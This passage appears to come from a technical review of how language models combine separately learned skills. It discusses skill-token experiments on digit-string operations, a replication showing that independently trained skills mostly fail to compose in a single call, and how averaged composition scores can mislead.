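The base model has already learned the held-out partner skill. In the digit experiment, it trained on roughly 150,000 items that involved adding 1 before it learned to shift digits, but none of its training prompts combined adding with shifting.

### Ways in which a mix can be unfamiliar

Suppose a model has learned shifting by training on items with up to three skills and up to eight digits, and that adding was the held-out skill. A test item can then be new in at least four ways.

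| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The partner | Shift, then add 1 |
| The combination of known partners | Shift, reverse and sort, if training paired shifting with each of the others but never used all three together |
| The number of skills | Four skills in one item |
| The length of the input | A string of nine digits |

If a model fails to shift and add on nine-digit strings, the tester can't tell whether the pairing of skills or the length of the strings caused the failure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that evaluations of reasoning often confuse longer problems with new combinations. They tested the two separately using the Countdown task, in which a model must combine given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. They trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers. To test length, they used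 puzzles with five numbers, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 68% of them within 32 attempts. To test new combinations, they removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions. The model still learned to use these patterns, although it had practised division and addition only in other arrangements.

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, similarly separates applying a known method to a larger problem from combining two distinct methods. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses finer grades for sequences of letter transformations. A sequence is "compositional" if training contained all its parts, "partially out of distribution" if training contained only some of them, and fully out of distribution if it contained none. Shifting and adding would be compositional if one counts the base model's training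 together with the token's, since between them they contained both parts, but partially out of distribution if one counts only the token's training, which contained just shifting.

When a mix includes a skill that the model has never learned, failure on it is weak evidence about the skills that the model did learn. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks brought only modest gains on tasks that needed further skills, such as calculating in several dimensions. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image-generating models, avoids this problem by including every value of every skill at least once in its training combinations. Otherwise, a held-out combination would test an unseen value instead of an unseen pairing.

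### The digit experiment

Berthon and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, an openly available model with half a billion parameters, on seven operations for strings of digits: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1, subtracting 1, reversing, polarity and identity. Adding and subtracting wrap around, so 9 plus 1 gives 0. The model trained on 100,000 items with one operation and then on 500,000 with one, two or three. The training strings had two, three, four, six or eight digits. The researchers kept lengths of five, seven and nine for testing, along with a quarter of the three-operation combinations. They put a random amount of padding in front of each item so that the model would not learn to tie an operation to a fixed position.

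They then froze this base model and taught it two new skills, shifting and inverted polarity. For each new skill they trained it six times, leaving out a different partner each time. They never left out reversing, because the base model could not reliably reverse strings of the lengths kept for testing. Each run used 100,000 training items, a third with the new skill alone, a third with one partner and a third with two partners.

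The experiment compared skill tokens with prompt tuning and LoRA. The skill tokens and the prompt-tuning prefixes each had 20 vectors and started from the same values. Pairing two new skills with six held-out partners gave 12 runs per method.

The test covered every order of the skills, with 200 items for each order and string length. That gives 400 items per length for pairs and 1,200 for groups of three. A model had to produce the whole string correctly.

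All three methods were nearly perfect on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, skill tokens did best, prompt tuning came second and LoRA did worst. The results for mixes of three skills were similar. A researcher who had tested only new strings in familiar mixes would have concluded that the methods taught the skills equally well.

Berthon and colleagues suggest that LoRA overfitted the training combinations because it had far more trainable parameters than the other methods. Prompt tuning and skill tokens had equally many, so they suggest that prompt tuning did worse because of where its vectors are placed. The block of skill tokens stands where an operation's name would, which may let the model treat it as one more operation, whereas the prompt-tuning prefix has no such place in the sequence.

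LoRA's low scores may have another cause. LoRA training changes how the model computes and never includes the held-out partner skill, adding, so the model may have become worse at adding without overfitting the skill of shifting. Testing the model on adding alone after LoRA training would help to separate these explanations. The ranking of the methods may also depend on the task. In Berthon and van der Schaar's later string-manipulation experiments, skill tokens worked with existing skills on both familiar and unfamiliar mixes. They trailed fine-tuning on combined skills, but the gap shrank as the models got larger.

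Skill tokens did not fully meet the criterion of equal scores either. In runs that made two passes over the same data instead of three, they averaged 0.85 on unfamiliar pairs for inverted polarity and 0.72 for shifting. If the familiar scores were close to 1, as in the main experiment, the gaps were about 0.15 and 0.28. The transfer was still good, and better than the alternatives achieved.

### More skills in the training items

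Berthon and colleagues varied $k_{\max}$, the largest number of skills in a training item, while keeping the total number of items at 100,000. The table shows the average success rate of skill tokens on mixes with a held-out partner.

| New skill | $k_{\max}$ in training | Unfamiliar mixes of two | Unfamiliar mixes of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted polarity | 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Inverted polarity | 2 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
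| Inverted polarity | 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Shifting | 1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Shifting | 2 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Shifting | 3 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Training on more complex items generally helped, but the rows differ in what is new at test time. With $k_{\max}=1$, the training items contain no partners, so every partner is new, and so is combining the token with another skill. With $k_{\max}=2$, a test item with two skills has only a new partner, while one with three also has more skills than any training item. Both columns isolate the effect of a new partner only when $k_{\max}=3$.

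Competence for inverted polarity rose from 0.60 to 0.85 even though the number of training pairs fell from about 50,000 to about 33,000. Practice with three skills evidently helped more with unfamiliar pairs than additional practice with pairs. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* similarly found that, with the number of training images fixed, a wider variety of combinations helped more than further examples of the same ones. Competence for shifting, however, stayed at 0.72.

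### Longer and shorter tokens

The researchers also varied the length of the token from one vector (896 numbers) to 200 vectors (about 179,000 numbers). They used adding as the held-out partner and trained on items with at most two skills. With five or more vectors, the success rate on familiar pairs was nearly perfect. The rate on unfamiliar pairs rose at first, then fell once the token had more than 20 vectors.

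Berthon and colleagues conclude that limited capacity pushes the token towards a general form of the skill. A small block has no room to store a separate solution for each partner, so it works better if it stores something that all the training items share. This explanation is plausible and fits LoRA's poor result, but the evidence comes from one held-out partner, and the best length could well differ for a harder skill or a larger model. Familiar mixes can't be used to choose the length, because five vectors and 200 look equally good on them.

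### What the averages hide

Each average above covers six held-out partners. The scores for the separate partners, again on mixes of two, are often far from the average.

| New skill, $k_{\max}$ | Sort up | Sort down | Add 1 | Subtract 1 | Identity | Polarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted polarity, 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Inverted polarity, 2 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
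| Inverted polarity, 3 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Shifting, 1 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Shifting, 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Shifting, 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

In four columns of the first row, the model scored almost exactly as it would if it applied inverted polarity and ignored the other skill. It scored 0.99 with identity and 0.95 with polarity, neither of which changes the answer, and zero with adding and subtracting, which do. For example, the inverted polarity of 472 is 101. Adding 1 to each digit first gives 583 and then 010, while adding 1 last gives 212, and both answers differ from 101 in every digit. The row's average of 0.36 therefore doesn't show that the model can combine inverted polarity with another skill about a third of the time.

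The scores of 0.15 and 0.06 with the sorting partners could be luck. A model that ignored the sort would still be right with probability $(n+1)/2^n$ on a string of $n$ digits. That is 75% for two digits and about 3.5% for eight, or roughly a third on average over the training lengths. So the first row contains no good evidence that the model could combine inverted polarity with anything.

After the same kind of training, shifting has a similar average score, 0.46, but fails differently. It scores close to a half with every partner operation, including identity. Identity changes nothing, so a model that applied the shift reliably would have got all of those items right. Having another operation in the prompt must therefore have been enough to disrupt the shift about half the time. Perhaps the shift token worked in only one of its two positions, before or after the other operation.

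With $k_{\max}=3$, shifting scored well with most partners but stayed near 0.5 with the two sorting partners. Sorting erases an earlier shift, so the model may never have shifted in these items, or it may have succeeded about half the time in each order. The scores on three skills are evidence against the first explanation. They were higher, at 0.82 with ascending sorting as the held-out partner and 0.73 with descending sorting. A later sort makes the shift irrelevant in about 53% of those items, so even if the model got all of these right, it must have succeeded on roughly 60% and 40% of the rest, respectively. It is unclear why the model would do worse with two skills than with three, and finding out would require separate scores for each order.

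Adding and subtracting show the opposite pattern. With $k_{\max}=3$, inverted polarity scored 0.88 when paired with adding but only 0.21 when the item also required a third skill. With subtracting, it fell from 0.86 to 0.47. With the other four partners, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.83, so the average of 0.65 for unfamiliar mixes of three is not close to the score with any of the six partners. Shifting also fell sharply, from 0.92 to 0.49 with adding and from 0.87 to 0.54 with subtracting.

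The token's starting values also mattered. In the runs above, each token started from the average of the vectors for the known operations. When Berthon and colleagues started from random values instead, the average score for inverted polarity on unfamiliar pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.63. They describe starting from the average as a marginal advantage, but nearly all of the loss came from two partner operations. The score with adding fell from 0.88 to 0.44, and the score with subtracting fell from 0.86 to 0.00, while the other four barely changed. Sampling error is small with hundreds of test items per length, so the main uncertainty in such scores is whether another training run would give the same result.

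Park and colleagues found that averages also mislead in Countdown, partly because of how researchers usually generate the puzzles. A random generator can produce the pattern A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so easy additive puzzles dominate the average. They therefore chose the patterns evenly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct 88% of the time when its expression divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a group of three.

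### From equal scores to a general skill

Equal scores show that a model has learned a reusable procedure only if several other things are true.

The items must require the target skill, and to test composition they must also require the partner skill. Items that pair inverted polarity with identity or polarity can be solved without the partner. Items that combine shifting with sorting can, in one of the two orders, be solved without shifting. Adding and subtracting meet both conditions for both new skills, so they are the most informative of the six partners.

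The model must also have mastered the partner at the string lengths in the test. Berthon and colleagues' base model was perfect on pairs of known operations up to four digits, but scored 90% at eight digits and 75% at nine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* tested the same base model on 100 six-digit and 100 eight-digit pairs, and it scored 96% and 90%. All of its errors were on pairs that used the same operation twice, which had never happened in its training. There were 11 such pairs at six digits and 19 at eight. The errors at these two lengths therefore came from an unfamiliar kind of mix, not weak mastery.

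At nine digits the base model scored only 84% on single operations. A model that failed every reversal and did everything else perfectly would score 86%, so reversing could account for nearly all of these errors. Reversing was a training partner in every run and never the held-out one, so failing at it on long strings would lower the familiar score for pairs but not the unfamiliar one, making the gap look smaller than it is. The base model's errors can't explain the worst results, though, because it scored 74% on new three-operation combinations at eight digits and at least 96% at up to four digits, far above the 0.21 for inverted polarity with adding and a third skill.

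The held-out partner must also differ from the training partners in some way that matters. When adding is held out, subtracting is still in the training data. Both operations swap odd and even digits, so they give the same answer for every string when inverted polarity comes last. For example, adding 1 to each digit of 472 gives 583, subtracting 1 gives 361, and inverted polarity turns both into 010. Half of the "unfamiliar" items with adding thus have the same answers as familiar items with subtracting. A stricter test would hold out both operations. Zhao and colleagues divided their skills by category for this reason.

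Training on a similar mix did not guarantee success, though. With $k_{\max}=2$, inverted polarity scored zero with subtracting although the training data included adding, and shifting did poorly with each kind of sorting although the training data paired it with the other kind. So a high score is weaker evidence when the partners are similar, but that similarity does not fully account for the results.

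Finally, no narrower explanation should fit the scores equally well. One such explanation is that the token has become another name for something the model could already do. *When Skills Fail to Compose*, for example, trained a block of vectors to reverse digits on a base model that already had an operation for reversing, and left adding out of the training. The new block then scored between 98% and 100% with all seven known operations, in either order, including the unfamiliar one, adding. But the block may have learned only to call up the existing procedure, in which case the generality was already in the base model. The same may be true of inverted polarity, which is equivalent to adding 1 and then applying polarity.

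Shifting is not equivalent to any sequence of the known operations, so it is a better test of whether a token can convey something new. Its scores of 0.92 with adding and 0.87 with subtracting are the strongest evidence in the experiment, because adding and subtracting change every digit and a model that skipped the shift would fail nearly all the longer items. Both scores are at least as high as the 0.87 with identity, so including a real second operation did not lower the score any more than an unfamiliar word in the prompt did.

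Shifting gives the same result whether it comes before or after adding, subtracting, polarity or identity, so a model can succeed on these mixes without keeping track of the order. Among the held-out partners, order matters only for the two kinds of sorting, where shifting scored about a half. A model that always sorted last would get exactly half of these items right. The results therefore support the view that the token conveys shifting in a form that works with new partners, but give much less support to the view that the model can put shifting in the right place in a sequence.

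The order does matter when inverted polarity is combined with adding or subtracting. After training with up to three skills, the model scored 0.88 over two equally common orders. It must therefore have scored at least 0.76 on each, so it handled both reasonably well.

### Level, gap and partner difficulty

A model that has learned nothing about shifting will meet the criterion of equal scores, because it will do about equally badly with every partner. The gap between the scores therefore means little unless we also know how high the scores are.

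The difficulty of the partners matters just as much. Let $a$ be the rate at which the model applies the target skill correctly in a mix and $b$ the rate for the partner. If errors are independent, then for pairs

$$\frac{\tau_S^{\text{OOD}}}{\tau_S^{\text{ID}}} = \frac{a_{\text{OOD}}}{a_{\text{ID}}} \times \frac{b_{\text{OOD}}}{b_{\text{ID}}}.$$

The tester wants to know whether $a$ stays the same when the partner is unfamiliar, but observes only the ratio on the left. These invented cases show how that ratio can be misleading.

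| Case | Target skill, familiar / unfamiliar | Partner, familiar / unfamiliar | $\tau^{\text{ID}}$ | $\tau^{\text{OOD}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill, equal partners | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| General skill, harder new partner | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Less general skill, easier new partner | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Skill hardly learned | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

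A tester who looked only at the gap would accept the last two models and reject the model with a general skill and a hard partner. Reporting the level as well would reveal the model that has hardly learned the skill. To catch the other two errors, the tester has to measure how well the model handles each partner without the target skill, on strings of the same length. Rotating the held-out partner, as Berthon and colleagues did, also helps, because every partner except reversing is then familiar in some runs and unfamiliar in another.

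The threshold for "about equal" is a matter of choice, and Berthon and colleagues don't set one. With fewer items, the threshold has to be looser. If both scores are near 0.8, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.055 with 400 separate items per score, and about 0.16 with 50.

### Combining two new skills

In a further experiment, Berthon and colleagues put the tokens for shifting and inverted polarity in the same prompt. Each token had been trained without the other. Its partner was also new in a stronger sense, because the base model had never learned that skill, which came only from the other token. They tested 50 strings at each length from two to eight digits and averaged the results over the six versions of each token. For comparison, they gave the base model 10 to 100 worked examples of each new skill in the prompt instead of the tokens.

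The tokens did better than the worked examples at every length, but far worse than they did on familiar mixes. *When Skills Fail to Compose* estimates from the published graph that their success rate fell from about 57% at two digits to about 21% at eight. These figures combine both orders of the tokens, and in the same paper's replication, one order was much more reliable than the other.

The 21% success rate at eight digits is better evidence of composition than the 57% at two digits. Inverted polarity leaves only zeros and ones, and a shift does not change a string of identical digits. A model that skipped the shift would therefore be right half the time at two digits, which is close to 57%. At eight digits it would be right less than 1% of the time, so the 21% success rate shows that the model often used both skills.

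### A test with natural language

Berthon and colleagues also tried skill tokens on Skill-Mix, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the frozen model. They chose two skills the model was poor at, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. A statistical syllogism applies what is true of most cases to a particular case. For example, most trains on this line are late and this train is on this line, so it will probably be late.

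For each of the two target skills, the researchers had GPT-5 write 300 training texts. A hundred showed the target skill alone, a hundred combined it with one other skill, and a hundred combined it with two. These other skills were self-serving bias, red herring, spatial reasoning and everyday physics. The two target skills never appeared together in a training text. They trained skill tokens, prompt tuning and LoRA on these texts, then asked for 50 short texts that each displayed both target skills. The skill tokens replaced the skills' names in the usual Skill-Mix prompt.

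After training on one target skill, all three methods reached similarly high success on that skill and did poorly on the other. The grader marks each skill separately, so unlike in the digit task, poor performance on the other skill does not lower the target skill's score. When the researchers put both separately trained tokens in the prompt, the model did well on both skills in the same text. Neither token alone had improved the other's skill, so the joint success probably depended on both.

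The experiment has no direct counterpart to the familiar score in the digit task, because it did not compare the same target skill with old and new partners of known difficulty. It also did not test a combined version of the other two methods. Berthon and colleagues argue that separately trained LoRA matrices and prefixes can't be combined without retraining, but *When Skills Fail to Compose* cites several earlier methods for merging or mixing them. GPT-5 wrote the training texts and graded the answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning the grader's style, as with GPT-4 in Zhao and colleagues' study. That could raise the scores for all three methods, but it would not easily explain why each token improved only its own skill.

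## Whether separately learned skills work together

In the digit experiment, nearly all the partner skills were operations the base model already had. A growing collection of skill tokens would also have to work with one another, and Berthon and colleagues tried only one such pair on digits. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (26 November 2026) tested 27 ordered pairs on four models. Nearly all the pairs failed, although the skills worked well on their own.

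### One call and two calls

The researchers used Berthon and colleagues' recipe to train a block of 20 vectors for each of six new skills. These were shifting right, shifting left, swapping neighbouring digits, inverted polarity, taking each digit's remainder after division by 3, and mirroring, which replaces a digit $d$ with $9-d$. As in the original experiment, they combined each new skill only with known operations during training, never with another new skill. They trained every skill three times, using a different sample of examples each time. The base models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Gemma-3-1B.

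Each model then received 300 strings of eight digits for every pair, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. In the one-call condition, the prompt contained both blocks and the model had to write the final answer immediately. In the two-call condition, the model applied one skill and wrote out the result, then applied the other skill to that result in response to a second prompt. The prompts always named the right skills in the right order, so the model never had to choose the skills or plan their order.

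The table gives mean accuracy over the 27 pairs, counting only inputs where copying the string or skipping a step gives a wrong answer.

| Base model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |

The product baseline predicts two-call scores of 100% for the three smaller models and 88.5% for the largest, and the actual scores match almost exactly. The largest model is lower mainly because it failed to learn the remainder skill in one of the three rounds of training. Without that round, its two-call accuracy is 98.1%. The one-call scores are far from the baseline. A tester who required 90% accuracy on each skill alone, at this string length, would have accepted 70 of the 72 trained skills.

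The researchers found the same gap when models edited short records containing a name, a city and a total. Three of the new skills changed the name and three changed the total. On pairs whose skills each worked alone, the three instruction-tuned Qwen models, from smallest to largest, averaged 7.6%, 1.1% and 2.0% in one call. The largest averaged 99.0% over two calls.

The digit skills did combine with the known operations used in their training. Median accuracy on these combinations was 100% in both orders on all four models. Berthon and colleagues had also found that shifting worked 92% of the time with adding, which they had left out of the training for shifting. Success with a held-out operation that the base model already knew therefore doesn't guarantee success with a skill that the model was taught separately.

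This makes it harder to choose the list of partners in the definition of competence. The list is supposed to contain skills that the model has already mastered, and the other five tokens qualify by any test of single skills. Suppose a model always succeeds when it combines shifting with any of six familiar operations, but succeeds only 7% of the time with each of five other new skills. If all eleven partners are equally common, its competence on pairs is 0.58. It would be 1 if the list contained only the familiar operations and 0.07 if it contained only the new skills.

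In three of the four models, the vectors that represent input words also help to choose the output words, so the model can write a skill token where a digit should be. The researchers blocked these outputs. Without the block, having all six skills installed cut the smallest model's accuracy on single skills from 100% to 8.9%. Its accuracy on pairs was about 1%, roughly the product of two such low scores, so the pairs no longer counted as interfering. The product baseline is therefore informative only when the single-skill scores are high.

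Over all pairs, only 10% to 16% of the models' answers matched the result of applying one skill and omitting the other, and more than half matched no simple error. The share was higher for shifting followed by inverted polarity, where 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, were what inverted polarity alone would give. With digits, the effect of the first skill was more likely to be missing, whereas with records the first edit appeared in 60% to 72% of outputs and the second in only 10% to 30%.

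### Two orders with the same answer

Shifting and inverted polarity give the same result in either order. The string 4165, for example, becomes 0101 either way. Berthon and colleagues mixed the two orders when they tested this pair, so their published success rates don't show whether both orders worked.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated this test on the original base model. The pooled scores fell within the published range of about 21% to 57%, but the scores for the two orders were very different.

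| Training run | Both orders | Shift first | Inverted polarity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 13.6% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 13.6% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 48.0% | 12.5% | 86.1% |

The scores with the shift first are about what a model would get if it ignored the shift. Such a model succeeds only when all $n$ digits of the answer are the same, which has probability $2^{1-n}$, or 14.2% on average over lengths two to eight. Runs 1 and 2 also had identical success rates at every length in this order, as expected if success depended only on which strings were all odd or all even. The model had probably not combined the two skills in this order.

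The replication therefore supports Berthon and colleagues' finding that two separately trained tokens can work together, but only for one order of the prompt. The same difference between the orders appeared in all three training runs on Gemma, two of three on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and one of three on the largest.

For most other pairs, order made little difference because both orders failed. Of the thirteen pairs that could be compared in both orders, the smallest model showed a consistent order effect on four in the main test, Gemma on three, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one and the largest model on none.

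### Distance from the digits

Adding a second block to the prompt brings in another skill, but it also moves the first skill 20 positions further from the digits. To separate these effects, the researchers increased the distance without adding a block. A language model represents word order with a position number for each token, so they raised the number of every token after the skill by 20.

The test covered 66 trained skills that all worked when they came directly before the digits. With only an empty gap in between, 63 of them failed, meaning that the skill's effect appeared in fewer than 20% of the answers. In training, at most two known operations, both with short names, had separated a skill from the digits, so the models may have learned to apply the skills only at close range. Putting five copies of the identity operation after the skill did little harm, but 20 copies reduced the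 median success rate to about 50% or less on every model.

Distance is not the whole problem, because accuracy on pairs stayed low even after the skills were trained to tolerate it. The researchers retrained every skill and, in half of the examples, inserted either random vectors or up to 20 copies of the word "the" before the digits. On the smallest model, all the retrained skills worked alone and with 20 random vectors or 20 copies of "the" inserted, but the median accuracy on pairs was still only 0.3%. On Gemma, most of the retrained skills also worked across the empty gap, but the median on pairs was 0%.

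Another possible explanation was that trained vectors disrupt the first skill only because they are larger than the random ones. To test this, the researchers replaced each partner with a block of random vectors of the same number and size. On the smallest model, the first skill survived the random block in all 81 combinations of pair and training run, whereas the real partner destroyed it in 73. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar results. On these two models, the damage must therefore come from something the partner learned. On Gemma and the largest Qwen model, the random blocks were often harmful too, so the test could not distinguish between the explanations.

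The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models by copying internal values from a prompt where the first skill worked into one where it failed. This raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases on the three smaller models. But the place in the model where copying helped varied from case to case, and they found no common fault.

### Replacing a partner with an equally good copy

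Arora and Goyal's definition identifies a partner skill by what it does, so if two blocks of vectors both reverse a string, either should work equally well as the partner in a test of competence. *When Skills Fail to Compose* tested this assumption in two ways.

The first test used the learned copy of reversing, which worked almost perfectly with all the base model's operations. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers applied either this copy or the built-in reversal after each of the six new skills. When the built-in reversal followed, the new skill's effect appeared in at least 96.9% of answers. With the learned copy, it appeared in fewer than 20% of answers in 16 of the 18 combinations of skill and training run. Both versions compute the same function, but training had paired the new skills only with the built-in one, so either that pairing or the learned vectors could explain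 the difference.

In the second test, the researchers retrained each skill on the two smaller Qwen models. In half of the two-skill examples, they paired it with another newly learned skill, whose vectors they kept frozen. They trained each skill with only some of its possible partners, then tested it with three kinds of partner and recorded the median accuracy over pairs.

| Partner in the test | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
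|---|---|---|
| The same vectors as in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new copy of the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| An operation kept out of the skill's training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every new copy scored at least 90% alone. The copies had the same training recipe and starting values, and differed only in the sample of training examples. Yet replacing one copy with another removed most of the skills' ability to work together. Training each skill with three versions of each partner, drawn at random, was not enough for it to work well with a fourth. More versions might have helped, but the study didn't test that.

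The researchers planned the comparison between familiar and held-out partners in advance, but added the new copies after seeing the results of that comparison. The drop is far too large to dismiss for that reason. However, it comes from only two related models and one training method, so other kinds of skill may behave differently.

A study of simulated robots found a much closer connection between how well a component works alone and how well it works with others. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) swapped versions of the small networks that control the stages of a task, such as reaching and grasping. In a task where two arms put a peg in a hole, one version succeeded 88% of the time alone and the others at most 32%. Including the best version changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage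 points. When the researchers blended the weights of good and bad versions, the component's success alone had a correlation of 0.94 with success on the whole task.

The robot's components take turns, each starting from the physical situation the previous one left. This is more like calling a language model twice than calling it once. A component's score alone may be a reasonable guide to combined performance when components pass finished results to one another, but a poor guide when they must work together inside a single computation.

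### Repairing a pair

The researchers tried to repair failing pairs by training on examples that combined the two skills, adjusting the 20 vectors of one of them. With eight examples, median accuracy on these pairs rose from about zero to between 4% and 52%, depending on the model. But the adjusted skill then largely failed on its own, with median accuracy between 1% and 23%.

Mixing in examples of the skill alone prevented most of this damage. After eight combined examples and eight of the single skill, accuracy was still between 89% and 99% on the adjusted skill alone, and between 6% and 70% on the pairs. Part of this benefit may come from having twice as many examples. When the total was kept at eight, using only combined examples usually gave a better result on the pair than using four combined and four single ones.

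Training on more data can make a pair of skills work together with little loss to either one. With 1,024 combined examples plus single-skill rehearsal, 26 of the 27 pairs reached a 95% success rate on each of the three smaller models. At the largest amounts of data, no skill in a repaired pair lost more than five percentage points when tested alone. Another option is to train a separate block for the whole pair, which leaves both original skills unchanged.

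However, these repairs hardly helped when the repaired skill was combined with a new one. On the smallest model, the researchers adjusted the second skill using 256 combined examples for each of several first skills, then tested it with a first skill they had left out. The repaired skill averaged 90.4% with the first skills used in the repair and 10.4% with the one left out, up from 5.7% before the repair. They ran this test on only one set of trained skills.

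A repair can also damage combinations that used to work, even if the skill still works alone. The researchers adjusted the first skill of a pair using eight examples and rehearsal. Its accuracy when followed by the identity operation then fell by a median of 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. The identity operation changes nothing, so the correct answers were the same as for the skill alone. Retesting only the repaired pair and the single skill would not have revealed the loss.

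### Skills stored in other forms

Most of these results concern learned vectors, but the researchers also wrote out each record-editing skill as a short document with a procedure and two worked examples. On the largest model, these documents raised one-call accuracy from 2% to 70% over all pairs of skills. Accuracy was highest, at 92%, when one skill changed the name and the other changed the total. The model still often failed when both skills changed the total, as in doubling it and then adding 5, where the order affects the answer.

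Accuracy on pairs that changed different fields fell from about 92% to between 41% and 62% when the prompt contained all six documents instead of only the two needed. The documents also gave the model information that the vectors did not, such as worked examples, so their advantage can't be attributed to written language alone.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that showing a model examples of the separate simple tasks could make it worse at the combined task, even when the examples included written reasoning. This was because the models had trouble identifying which skills to use and how to put them together.

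Combining skills by changing a model's weights is similarly difficult. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) studied questions that required one fact from each of two separately trained LoRA adapters. Combining the facts was very difficult unless the adapters' training data contained closely matching examples of two-step reasoning.

Adapters, too, work better when used in turn. In *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026), an AI agent switched between two adapters, each trained on a different made-up language. It solved 8 of 50 tasks that needed both, close to the 11 expected from multiplying the separate success rates. The low score therefore seems to come mainly from weakness in the individual skills, with little further loss from combining them.

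### How far the failures reach

The models in *When Skills Fail to Compose* are small and date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks are artificial. The digit results cover only two families of models. Attempts to extend the digit study to a Llama and a Mistral model failed before combinations could be tested, because the training recipe did not produce reliable single skills in either. After the runs, the researchers also relaxed their standard for accepting a single skill, because the Qwen base models were unreliable on nine-digit strings. The failures to combine skills remained under every version of the standard that left any pairs to test.

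A more important limit is that the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using two calls gives the model an intermediate result and more computation, and the study doesn't separate their effects. A model that wrote down the shifted string before inverting its polarity might do as well in a single call.

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine facts they know. It asked questions such as which of two events came first, and counted a failure only if the model reliably knew each date. Three models that were about equally reliable on single facts failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of such comparisons. The samples were small (the 47% is nine of 19 questions), but the range again shows that models can know facts and still fail to combine them. When the models could reason in writing before answering, failures across the study's questions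 fell by a factor of three to five, though many remained.

The results are also compatible with Berthon and colleagues' more encouraging test with Skill-Mix, in which a model used two separately trained tokens in one text. The November researchers describe their language results as "neither a replication nor a contradiction" of that study. They trained their record-editing skills alongside only the identity operation, whereas Berthon and colleagues trained their tokens with real partner skills. A record also had to match the correct answer exactly, while GPT-5 judged whether a Skill-Mix text displayed each skill. Finally, a text can contain two forms of argument without applying one to the result of the other.

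*Reasoning with Neologisms*, a 2026 workshop paper by Berthon and van der Schaar, gives further reason for optimism. They trained some skill tokens by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of showing it what to write. Combined with the model's existing skills, these tokens did as well as skills the model had learned in its weights. Such training sometimes only makes a model better at picking answers it could already find by trying repeatedly, so the researchers also measured success over several attempts. They concluded that the model had acquired the skills. Combinations with existing skills also worked well in the November study, but neither result shows whether two tokens trained separately would work together.

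### Scores by order, partner, implementation and revision

A competence report should give the success rate for each order of a pair of skills separately, even when the correct answer is the same for both. In the replication, an average of 48% combined success rates of about 13% in one order and 86% in the other. The report should also separate partner skills the base model already had from those learned later, and say whether the model had practised with each partner.

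Scores by implementation require at least one more trained copy of each learned partner. If accuracy drops when the tester swaps the copies, the original score measured how well two particular blocks work together, and a user who installs another version can't rely on it. The tester should first confirm that the new copy works alone, since a weak copy would also lower the score.

Once a skill is revised, its earlier scores no longer apply. The tester needs to retest the skill alone and in the combinations that used to work, and also combine it with some skills that were not involved in the revision. The tester should report all these scores with the test conditions, especially whether the model could write intermediate results.

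Six skills make 30 ordered pairs to test, but 100 skills make 9,900, and three versions of every skill raise that to 89,100. The November researchers tried to use the internal features of single skills to predict which pairs would fail, but none of their eight tests on new models succeeded. For untested pairs, they suggest separate calls, which took between 1.6 and 2.1 times as long as one call in their digit experiments.

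## What a skill score says about general ability

A model that scores 0.95 on a sorting dataset has done well at sorting those items. People who read such a score usually want to know something broader, such as whether they can trust the model with a spreadsheet or how able it is overall. To get from the score to a conclusion of that kind, they need four premises:

1. Success on the items shows that the model used the skill.
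2. The items represent the situations in which the skill matters.
3. Success in those situations predicts success in others.
4. Scores on many skills add up to general ability.

A dataset can be a good test of a skill that few people need. For example, success at sorting long random digit strings is good evidence that a model can sort digits, but few people need digits sorted.

### Construct validity

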